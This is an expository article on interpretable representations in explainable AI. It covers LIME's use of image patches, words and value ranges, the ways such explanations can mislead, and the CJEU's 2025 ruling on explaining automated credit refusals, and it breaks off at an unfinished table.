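# Interpretable Representations for Explaining AI Models in Familiar Concepts

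## When an explanation uses concepts its reader does not have

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI models and their outputs understandable to people. Its methods produce explanations such as ranked lists of the inputs that mattered, highlighted pictures, small sets of rules and paragraphs of text. An accurate explanation can still be useless to a reader who does not have the concepts it uses. One remedy is an interpretable representation, which re-describes a model's inputs or inner workings in units the reader already knows, such as words, regions of a photograph or the signs a doctor looks for.

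A model that predicts star ratings from the text of food reviews shows the problem on a small scale. An embedding model first turns each review into a list of numbers. The smaller of the two current models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* produces 1,536 numbers by default. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (flow charts of yes-or-no tests), then predicts the rating from those numbers. In OpenAI's *Classification using embeddings* (2022), a forest of 100 trees got 78% of 200 test reviews right, though 134 of the 200 had five stars, so always predicting five stars would have scored 67%. One review in the data, shown in OpenAI's *Get embeddings from dataset* (2022), is titled "Arrived in pieces" and has one star.

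Suppose the forest predicts one star for that review. One description lists the numbers that went in and the thresholds they crossed: coordinate 812 was below 0.013, coordinate 40 was above −0.002, and so on through a hundred trees. Another is that the words "pieces" and "not pleased" pulled the rating down. (The thresholds and words are illustrative.) Both could be true, but the shopkeeper who wants to know what went wrong can use only the description in words.

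The shopkeeper is the explainee, the person who receives an explanation. The list of 1,536 numbers is an internal representation, the form in which a model encodes its inputs and intermediate results. The whole system is a black box, meaning that its workings are either hidden from the explainee or too complex to follow. Sokol and Flach (2021) take this distinction between secrecy and complexity from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*. The review model is both hidden and complex. The embedding model runs on OpenAI's servers, where the shopkeeper can't inspect it. The forest can be printed out, but the printout would help almost nobody. Sokol and Flach treat opacity as a matter of degree that depends on what the observer knows and can understand.

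### The assumption in Sokol and Flach's definition

Sokol and Flach define explainability by its effect: it consists of insights that lead to understanding. They then break it into parts, which the course slides *Defining Explainability* set out as a formula:

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}\,(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Background Knowledge})$$

The bar can be read as "given". Transparency is insight, of any complexity, into how a system operates. Reasoning is the processing of that insight by a mind or an algorithm. Background knowledge comes from outside the system and consists of what the explainee already knows about the domain and about machine learning, together with the setting in which they receive the explanation. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, describe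 background knowledge as the "abstracted residue" of a person's whole experience, which everyone uses to connect new information to old.

Under this definition, transparency is not enough. Sokol and Flach give the example of an object falling off a table. Anyone can watch it fall, but how much they understand depends on how much physics they know.

The formula also assumes, as Sokol and Flach state explicitly, that the explainee's background knowledge aligns with the transparent representation of the model. The review forest violates this assumption. A reader may know exactly how decision trees work and have every threshold on paper, but still be unable to reason from them, because nobody has background knowledge about coordinate 812. This is a vocabulary mismatch, meaning that the explainee's concepts do not match the model's internal representation. Sokol and Flach's remedy is an interpretable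 representation.

Many models need no such remedy. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is transparent as long as it has a reasonable number of inputs. Its reader needs some knowledge of the domain and of machine learning (what a weight means, why the inputs must be on a common scale, what happens when two inputs rise and fall together). Similarly, a drawing of a shallow decision tree is already an explanation if the reader can trace a path from top to bottom and the tests along it concern meaningful things. With a deep tree over the same inputs, most readers lose track of the branches, even though they understand the individual tests.

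Even the easy cases assume knowledge that their designers may overlook. Sokol and Flach cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which drawings of decision trees misled people without technical training. These readers knew what every input meant but did not know the convention for reading the drawings, and they took the test at the top of the tree to be the most important one.

### Four kinds of mismatch

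Sometimes the units of an explanation mean nothing to the reader, as with embedding coordinates. Sokol and Flach (2019) give a more everyday example in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, a checklist for describing explanation methods. People understand an explanation in terms of a room's temperature, but no one has a feel for a squared sum of the room's temperature and its height, even though it is just as exact. Which units are meaningless also depends on the reader. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" (within the layer of cells that lines an organ), which is gibberish to a patient.

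Pixels are a subtler example, because the reader can see them. Marconato and colleagues imagine a photograph of a red sports car that a model tags as "positive". A heatmap marks the pixels that mattered most for the tag. But the same pixels show that the object is a car, that it is red and that it is sporty, so the reader cannot tell which of these the model relied on, or how it would treat a red bicycle.

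An explanation can also contain too many units to follow, even if the reader knows every one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, observe that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, it is unreasonable to expect any user to understand the prediction, even if they can inspect each weight. A review model with a separate weight for every word in the dictionary would have this problem, even though individual words such as "stale" and "delicious" are easy to understand.

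Mismatches of meaning are harder to notice, because nothing about a familiar word shows that the model and the reader use it differently. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) describe an odd example in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google, and trained only the numbers that encode that word, so that it became a request for single-sentence answers. When they asked the model for ten synonyms of the new word, one was "lack".

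Adding "Give me a lack answer" after each question cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The phrase also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a separate Google model, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. For both models, "lack" works as a request for brevity, a meaning it does not have for English speakers. A person who read the word in an explanation of either model would misunderstand it and have no reason to suspect the mistake.

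Hewitt and colleagues call that experiment informal, and their systematic tests suggest that one-word labels usually have weak effects. Across seven concepts, the first synonym Gemma generated closed an average of 25% of the gap between its default behaviour and the behaviour the new word had been trained to produce. Gemma's longer descriptions closed 83%.

The same problem can arise with labels made by people. Marconato and colleagues note that researchers often take concept labels from existing collections, where a label may have a familiar name but a meaning incompatible with the one a particular user gives it. They want a stricter check than a shared name. Roughly, if a unit in the model stands for colour, its value should stay the same when someone changes an object's shape but not its colour. If the value changes, the unit encodes something besides colour, whatever its label. They add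 that passing this check does not by itself make a unit interpretable.

Finally, the model's concept may have no human counterpart. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write M for the set of machine concepts and H for the set of human ones, so M − H contains the concepts that only the machine has. Their example is the 37th move of the second game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it was based on a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still do not understand. Concepts in H − M, which humans have and the model lacks, can mislead people who write explanations, because an explanation that uses them will read well but describe nothing in the model.

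Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but they argue that relying on descriptions would be impractical. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, and we could not form "courthouse" or "houseboat". Explaining a missing concept in familiar words can therefore leave the reader with too many units. They also doubt that larger models will converge on human concepts without anyone's help. The gap may have seemed to narrow as models approached human performance, they argue, but it will probably widen as models surpass people. This is a forecast, and they offer no measurements to show whether the gap is narrowing or widening.

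### What an interpretable representation is

Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, describe an interpretable representation as an interface between a computer-readable encoding and pieces of information that a person can digest. In symbols, let X be the space the model works in and Z the space of descriptions in units the explainee knows. An interpretable representation is a map

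$$h : X \to Z.$$

X may contain raw inputs, such as pixels or table rows, or activations, which are the numbers a neural network layer produces for a given input. Z is hard to specify because it depends on the person's background knowledge, which is vague and, as Sokol and Flach admit, not easy to extract or model.

Z often consists of strings of ones and zeros, with 1 for a unit that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The title "Arrived in pieces" becomes (1, 1, 1), one digit for each word. To find out what "pieces" contributed, we change its digit to 0, which gives (1, 1, 0), and translate the result back into an input for the model. This requires a map h from Z to X, which deletes the word and computes a new embedding for what remains. We then run the forest on the new 1,536 numbers. The change in the prediction measures the word's influence, and no one has to interpret a coordinate.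 In practice h starts from the stored text of the review, since the coordinates do not list the words. A method that only reads concepts off a model, and never feeds an altered description back in, does not need h.

Text makes the return journey easy. An image classifier cannot accept a picture with a hole in it, so something has to fill the gap. Tables are more awkward still. Sokol and Flach take a numerical column, $x_2$, and cut it into three ranges: below 40, from 40 up to 80, and 80 or more. If the row to be explained has the value 70, the unit for that column is

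$$h_2(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 40 \le x_2 < 80 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Explanations use ranges because people tend to think "high sugar content" rather than "70 g of sugar per 100 g". But converting a 1 or a 0 back to a number then requires a random draw, because values of 41 and 79 are treated as identical, as are 0 and 100. The choice of ranges therefore determines which differences an explanation can contain.

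A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short weighted sum, that approximates the black box, often only for inputs close to one case. It simplifies the computation, whereas an interpretable representation changes the concepts used in the explanation. LIME combines the two, which makes them easy to confuse, but either can be used alone. A weighted sum of five embedding coordinates would be a short surrogate for the review forest, but as meaningless to a reader as the forest itself. A forest of a hundred deep trees over the presence of words would use familiar concepts, but no one could follow its computation.

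An explanation's units and its surrogate model can also fail separately. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". An explanation built on the presence or absence of image patches cannot express that rule, however good the surrogate, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. Even with familiar units, there may be no faithful weighted sum if the black box is highly non-linear close to the case being explained.

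### Fidelity, soundness and completeness

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) divides it into soundness and completeness, terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is the extent to which each component of an explanation is true of the underlying system. Completeness ("the whole truth") is the extent to which the explanation describes all of that system. Designers reduce soundness when they present a set of rules for a system that adds up weighted features. They reduce completeness when they show only some of the similar listeners that a music recommender uses.

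Sokol and Flach suggest measuring soundness by comparing the model's outputs with the explanation's, for instance by how well their rankings agree, and completeness by the share of cases to which the explanation applies. That share is convenient, but it measures how far an explanation generalises, which is only part of what Kulesza and colleagues meant by completeness. A rule could apply to every review in the shop and still leave out most of what the forest does with them.

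The sugar ranges show how changing an explanation's vocabulary can make it less sound or less complete. Suppose a model's score jumps once a product passes 60 g of sugar. "Between 40 and 80 g raises the score" is then unsound, because it is false of a product with 45 g. "Sugar content matters" is true but less complete, because it omits the jump. No explanation that uses only those three ranges can describe the jump accurately. Whenever h merges cases for which the model gives different outputs, it sets a minimum error for every explanation built on it.

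### Teaching the reader, or handing over the reasoning

An explanation can re-express a model's terms in concepts the reader already has, but it can also teach the reader new ones. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, hold that the explainer must use terms the explainee knows and properly introduce any unfamiliar idea the interpretation requires. Hewitt and colleagues want to go further and coin words for machine concepts. A new word also helps keep readers from assuming that a machine concept is the same as a familiar human one. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

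They acknowledge that naming a concept does not make a reader understand it. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people can learn some things only with help, and they think new words work best for concepts of this kind. This is why the researchers who looked for new chess concepts in the program AlphaZero tested them on grandmasters.

Teaching can also take a long time. Atakishiyev and colleagues recall a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that a proper answer depended on what the reporter already knew, and that any answer could lead to more questions.

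Sokol and Flach propose using an algorithm to analyse the deep decision tree, rather than teaching the reader or introducing new words. The algorithm searches for a neighbouring endpoint, one that shares a parent with the endpoint the case landed on but gives a different prediction, and reports the difference between the two. The reader then sees a single comparison instead of the whole tree. This works only if the units in the comparison mean something to the reader. In a tree from the review forest, the same search would return a small change in coordinate 812, which the reader could not interpret.

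## Explaining an image classifier through image patches

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It explains a prediction in terms of pieces of the input. LIME is "local" because it explains one prediction at a time, and "model-agnostic" because it needs only the classifier's outputs and so works with any classifier. For a photograph, the pieces are patches, and the explanation is the photograph with everything greyed out except the few patches that contributed most to the label.

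The best-known test of LIME used a deliberately flawed classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through Inception, Google's image-recognition network, and used the outputs of an early layer to train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

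The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue, and the majority decided.

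Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 participants trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow, usually as one guess among several. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the sample was small. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may have caused part of the change. Snow also suits this kind of explanation unusually well, because everyone recognises it and it fills whole regions of a picture.

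### From a photograph to a short list of patches

LIME first divides the photograph into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It uses a standard algorithm such as SLIC, which clusters pixels by colour and position. If there are d′ patches, the interpretable representation of the original photograph x is a string x′ of d′ ones.

LIME then makes altered copies of the image. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many patches to keep and which ones, and marks the rest with 0 in a new string z′. It greys out the patches marked 0 to produce a picture z, runs the classifier f on z, and records f(z), the probability of the label being explained. LIME typically repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

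Copies that resemble the original should count for more, because the aim is to describe the classifier's behaviour near this one photograph. Each copy therefore gets the weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where D is a distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

LIME then looks for a simple surrogate model g that reproduces the recorded outputs. With N altered copies, numbered by i, it picks the g that makes this total smallest:

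$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\bigr)^2}_{\text{loss}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Omega(g)}_{\text{penalty}}$$

The candidates for g are weighted sums, g(z′) = w · z′, with one weight per patch. The loss adds up the squared differences between the classifier's and surrogate's outputs, so a low loss means high fidelity near x. Ω penalizes complexity. For photographs and text, it is zero if at most K weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, which limits the surrogate to K patches. The explanation is the g that minimizes the sum of the loss and Ω.

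LIME selects K patches with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak weights to zero, because trying every possible set of K patches would take too long. It then sets the selected patches' weights by ordinary least squares. In 2016, explaining one of Inception's predictions took about ten minutes.

This objective does not score the patches themselves. The image is cut into patches before the optimisation starts, and the penalty only limits how many appear in the explanation, so a patch that means nothing to a reader is penalised no more than one that covers a face.

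When the patches fall on recognisable things, they can help explain even a classifier's mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues gave Inception a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Its top guesses were "electric guitar" (32%), "acoustic guitar" (24%) and "Labrador" (21%). The patches supporting "electric guitar" lay on the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so confusing the two looks reasonable.

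### The same steps for text

For text, words take the place of patches, and LIME deletes them as in the "Arrived in pieces" example. D becomes the cosine distance, a standard measure of how much two texts differ in their words, and K limits the number of words in the explanation. LIME can do this however opaque the classifier's own encoding is. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, used a forest of 1,000 trees that took averaged word embeddings as input, much like the shopkeeper's review model.

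Another classifier in the paper sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test posts right. The explanations of its predictions listed words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare this classifier with one trained after many such words had been removed. The original did better on the newsgroup test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on a new set of web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). The participants knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. When they saw a few posts with explanations beside the text, they were good at picking the classifier that did better on the new pages. Anyone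 choosing by test accuracy would have picked the other one.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME's fidelity directly. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so that they knew which words mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. This is good evidence for the procedure, but the classifiers and the explanations both used words as their units, so the test doesn't show how well LIME works when the units differ.

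### A false account in familiar words

Even when every unit is an ordinary word, a weighted sum can misdescribe the model. Suppose a model outputs the probability that a review is positive, and for the review "This film is not bad", only "not" and "bad" affect its output. Suppose also that a sample's weight halves for each of these two words deleted, as in LIME's formula with D² equal to the number of words deleted and a suitable σ.

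| Words kept | Model's output | Sample weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| "bad" only | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.3 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| neither | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.1 |

The weighted sum that minimises the loss, with a constant term added, is

$$g = 0.1 + 0.5\,z_{\text{not}} + 0.2\,z_{\text{bad}}.$$

The explanation therefore lists "not" at +0.5 and "bad" at +0.2. Adding "bad" to a review that contains neither word lowers the model's output from 0.5 to 0.1, but adding it when "not" is already there raises the output from 0.4 to 0.9. A weighted sum has only one weight for "bad", so the 0.2 is an average of −0.4 and +0.5 that gives more weight to the samples closest to the review. A reader who sees this weight will conclude that "bad" raises the model's output, although it does so only when "not" is present.

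The positive weight reflects a real effect in this review, where deleting "bad" would lower the score, but it misleads a reader who applies it to another sentence. The fit does not look terrible either. The weighted R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, is 0.62.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) described the same problem in a real sentiment network. LIME's explanation of one sentence gave "not" a positive influence, and a reader who assumed the same influence in a second sentence would have been wrong. The paper proposed replacing the weighted sum with a rule, called an anchor. For example, if "not" and "bad" are both present, the network predicts "positive" with a probability of at least 95% over similar sentences. It is clear where the rule applies, but it gives no information about sentences that lack either word. In the paper's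 user study, people who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new cases more accurately, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations.

Changing the units would also repair the example. With a third unit for the pair "not bad", the weighted sum

$$g = 0.5 - 0.1\,z_{\text{not}} - 0.4\,z_{\text{bad}} + 0.9\,z_{\text{not}}\,z_{\text{bad}}$$

matches the model exactly. Sokol and Flach recommend this kind of grouping, because a plain list of words discards their order and the meaning they carry together. They ran no experiments on text, however, on the grounds that there are too many ways of splitting and preparing it for a narrow study to settle much. Someone also has to know which groups to include, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the length of the text.

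*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) supports the same conclusion mathematically. It derives the weights LIME assigns when a model is built from tests of whether words are present. If the model only checks for a single word, LIME correctly gives that word a weight of one and every other word zero. One of the paper's examples is a model that fires if a text contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gives large weights to the words that decide the prediction, but a list of weights cannot show that "food" is enough on its own while the other two words must appear together.

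### What goes in the hole

LIME can delete words from a text, but it cannot delete a patch from an image, because an image classifier requires a fixed-size grid with a colour in every cell, and no colour marks a cell as empty. In practice, LIME paints over the patch instead. The patch's weight then measures the effect on the classifier's output of having the patch rather than the paint, although a reader will take it as the contribution of the patch alone.

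Sokol and Flach tested how much the colour used to cover the patches matters. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, resized them to 256 by 256 pixels and used SLIC to divide them into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 patches. They varied the number of covered patches from none to all, with 100 random arrangements at each step, and measured how much Inception v3's probability for its original top label changed. They repeated this for 11 colouring methods: six fixed colours, four random schemes, and the mean colour of each patch, which they identify as LIME's usual choice.

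Mean colour hid the least, while the other ten methods gave results nearly identical to one another. Mean colour's disadvantage grew as the patches got smaller, because a small patch is often almost uniform and painting it with its own mean colour hardly changes it. A photograph with every patch painted this way looks like a blurred version of itself. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, had already found this pattern in a smaller run with 100 photographs and eight ways of painting.

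The colour used to cover patches can greatly change the prediction. Inception gave one photograph an 84% probability of showing an Eskimo dog. Sokol and Flach divided the photograph into 11 patches and covered all but one. The probability was still 78% when they filled each covered patch with its mean colour, and 56% when they gave each a different random colour, which leaves the outlines visible. It fell to 15% when they covered the patches with black.

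Sokol and Flach conclude that designers should avoid mean colour, but the experiment does not show that black is a neutral replacement. Part of the drop could occur because pictures full of black shapes would have been rare in the network's training data. A fixed colour is also neutral only if no label is biased towards it, and they point out that a blue patch may suggest sky or water. They leave the choice of a neutral colour as an open problem.

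Their results led them to question the husky study. Painting a patch of snow with its mean colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the classifier's output may barely change and LIME may miss the snow's influence. This objection to the method is fair, but it barely weakens the study's conclusion, because Ribeiro and colleagues had built the classifier to rely on snow, and its predictions on the 60 extra photographs confirmed that it relied on snow or a light background. Their paper also describes the hidden patches as greyed out, which would hide snow better than its mean colour does. The objection matters more when nobody knows the classifier's flaw in advance, because there is then no known flaw against which to check the patches LIME highlights.

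Other replacements have their own problems. For image explanations in *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the chosen patches and laid them over a different photograph. They found that Inception was still more than 90% confident of "beagle" for some bizarre composites, and inferred that having legs, or not being underwater, mattered less to the network than a person would expect. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses photorealistic perturbations, in which an image generator fills the gap with plausible content. This avoids the black shapes, but sometimes puts back what was meant to be removed, since the most realistic way to fill a gap in a snowy field is with more snow.

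### Patches that follow objects

Super-pixels group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so they often split one object into several pieces or merge it with its background. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduced DSEG-LIME, which changes only how LIME divides the image. It replaces super-pixels with the output of Segment Anything, a model trained to outline whatever is in a picture. It then discards very small segments and arranges the rest in a tree, with a car above its doors and windshield, for example, so the user can choose how fine the segments should be.

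They compared DSEG with four older ways of cutting an image into patches, adjusted to produce a similar number of patches, on 100 ImageNet photographs. Each explanation picked out up to three patches. With standard LIME, covering those patches changed the classifier's label in 72 cases for DSEG, against 39 for SLIC and 44 for the best of the older methods. Keeping only those patches preserved the label in 77 cases for DSEG, against 74 for SLIC and 79 for an older method called Watershed. DSEG therefore had a clear advantage only on the first test. Its explanations also took up slightly more of the picture on average, and covering a larger area makes the label easier to change.

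In a study, 87 Mechanical Turk participants preferred DSEG's explanations, rating them 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.01 for SLIC and 3.25 for the best-rated alternative. They judged how well each explanation fitted their intuition and the predicted label, so a neat outline around the dog will score well whatever the classifier used. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. In their main comparisons, they report results from tests that cover parts of the image, but not how closely the surrogate matched the classifier.

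Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured how well the surrogate fits the network when the patches are drawn in different ways. The network sorts scanned documents into 16 types, and they explained its output on invoices, budgets and forms, painting hidden regions black. The surrogate's R² averaged 0.218 with SLIC patches, 0.389 with Quickshift, another common superpixel method, and 0.557 with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Repeated runs on the same scan also agreed most with text boxes. The average correlation between their rankings of regions was 0.933, against 0.792 for SLIC and 0.432 for Quickshift.

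Much of the gain seems to come from having fewer weights to estimate, though Telnoff and colleagues partly credit the use of meaningful units. A plain grid of 16 rectangles, which ignores the content of the page, reached an R² of 0.508 and a correlation of 0.975, while adding a fine background grid to the text boxes lowered R² to 0.285. The text boxes clearly beat the grid when Telnoff and colleagues started from a blank page and restored regions in order of importance, with the network's confidence in its label recovering sooner. But an R² of 0.557 is still modest, slightly below that of the "not bad" surrogate.

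The choice of patches also determined which flaws became visible. Many scans in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the type of document, and earlier researchers had shown that obscuring these codes greatly reduces networks' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 scans by hand. In 15 of them, the explanation with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC patches, the code ranked among the top five in only five of those 15 scans, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39.

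The code is small, and SLIC usually merged it with the blank paper around it. Because the text-box results determined which 15 scans to compare, the count doesn't measure how often SLIC would have found a code that the text boxes missed. An auditor who relied on SLIC would still probably have overlooked the shortcut in most of those scans, whereas snow behind a wolf is hard to miss with almost any patches.

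No single way of dividing an image into patches works for every image. Knab and colleagues warn that whole-object patches may do worse than older methods where specialist knowledge determines what counts as a meaningful feature. Patches of any shape also show only where the evidence is, like the heatmap of the red sports car. Other tools, such as tests for concepts inside the network, are needed to find out which property mattered.

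In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the surrogate's fidelity for each explanation and showing it to the user. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that predict how authentic an image seems to people, follows this advice. It computes the surrogate's weighted fit for each image and interprets each LIME map in light of the result. The highlighted patches alone don't show how well the surrogate fits the classifier.

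## Explaining a credit score to the person refused

The columns of a credit table are easier to explain than pixels, because most applicants know what income, rent and missed payments are. Explaining how a model used those numbers is harder. In a dispute over an Austrian phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on how companies must explain this.

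The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer, referred to as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment of CK's credit standing by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specialises in such assessments. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was good, which makes the refusal puzzling.

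The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information, but the company appealed, arguing that its logic was a trade secret. In a final decision, an Austrian court found that the company had infringed the GDPR, at the very least by not properly explaining why it couldn't give CK the information. The Vienna court that had to enforce this decision then asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet must do in practice.

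### What the court required

The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A&O Shearman's *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that a company can't meet this duty by simply handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

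The court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which lets them give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. An explanation they can't follow doesn't help them do either. A full printout of the scoring algorithm would be sound and complete but would still fail the court's test. It would also fail under Sokol and Flach's definition of explainability, in which understanding depends on what the explainee already knows.

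The CJEU also said it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* presents this as part of what a company must do, but the press release words it as a suggestion. Such an explanation might be "We refused you because your income is 30,000. At 32,000 we would have accepted you." It compares the refusal with acceptance, the foil that matters most to the applicant, and it needs no machine learning vocabulary.

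The explanation must also be true of the decision. The subjects listed at the head of the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) include "Verification of the accuracy of the information provided". According to A&O Shearman, CK can demand to know about any discrepancy between the result the company reported to CK and the result of the actual profiling. Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual result, so a clear account of a score that played no part in the refusal would not be enough.

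CK can't check this alone. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access in such cases, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a law. The authority has to balance the two sides' interests, but once it has the real procedure, it can also compare that procedure with what the company told the customer.

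The legal blog Data Protection Report doubts whether authorities have the technical expertise for this work. It also points out that the ruling leaves open what a company owes when even the model's developers don't fully understand how it reaches a decision. Explaining a single decision by such a model may be expensive, and the explanation may still be approximate.

### Does more detail help?

An experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority supports the court's doubts about step-by-step descriptions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults online and randomly assigned each of them one of four kinds of explanation:

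- an overview of all the data available to the algorithm
- a description of only the features that were important to the decision
- a combination of the two
- the same combination with the exact rule that the algorithm applied

Each participant judged the algorithm's decisions on five invented credit applications. They knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correctly accepting or challenging its decisions. On average, the overview of the data worked best. People who received more information about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident in judging its decisions but judged them worse on average.

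The overview helped people notice faulty logic, such as a failure to use a relevant fact about the applicant, but made them worse at spotting a wrong entry in the data. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information gives people more to search through. It may also lead them to check whether the algorithm followed its rule when they should be asking whether the rule makes sense.

The experiment is a limited guide to real refusals. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched the predictions of a simplified model they had built from credit files, but real lenders consider more than the risk of missed payments. None of the four explanations showed how different data would have changed the result, so the court's suggestion remains untested. The overview that worked best would probably not satisfy the court either, because a list of available data does not show which items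 the algorithm used or how it used them.

### Turning a row of numbers into ranges

LIME can explain a credit decision much as it explains a photograph, but it uses ranges of values, like those for sugar content, instead of patches. The ranges are usually quartiles, each containing a quarter of the people in the data. Columns with categories, such as type of housing, don't need to be divided into ranges. For each column, LIME gives other rows a one if they match the applicant's range or category and a zero if they don't, then fits its weighted sum to these numbers. As with sugar, this coding hides differences within the applicant's range and treats all the other ranges as the same.

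Suppose a lender's model refuses everyone with an income below 32,000 and accepts everyone else. One of the income ranges used to explain the model's decisions runs from 25,000 to 40,000. An applicant who earns 30,000 and one who earns 35,000 therefore both have the description "income between 25,000 and 40,000", but the model refuses the first and accepts the second. No surrogate model that works from this description can predict both decisions correctly.

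Now take a sample of 100 people, with 25 in each of four ranges: below 25,000, from 25,000 to 40,000, from 40,000 to 60,000, and 60,000 or more. Let the model's output be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. Of the 25 people in the applicants' range, 10 earn less than 32,000, so the average output there is 0.40. Outside it, the model refuses the 25 lowest earners and accepts the 50 highest, which gives an average of 25/75, or 0.33. With a constant term and equal weight for every person, the best-fitting sum is

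$$g = 0.33 + 0.07\,z_{\text{income}}.$$

Both applicants are told that an income between 25,000 and 40,000 slightly raises the chance of refusal. This is false for the applicant who earns 35,000. For the one who earns 30,000, it leaves out the only useful fact, that earning another 2,000 would have led to acceptance. Both applicants could already understand income as an exact figure, so using ranges made the explanation less accurate without making it much easier to understand.

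Sokol and Flach also object to the common practice of using one set of ranges for every applicant. They compare it to cutting up one photograph and applying the same patches to unrelated pictures.

### Changing the explanation by changing the sample

The weight of 0.07 depends on who is in the sample as well as on the model. Keep the same model, the same ranges and the same 25 people between 25,000 and 40,000, and change only the number of people outside that range:

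| People below 25,000 | People at 40,000 or more | Average output outside the range | Weight of the applicant's income range |
|---|---|---|---|
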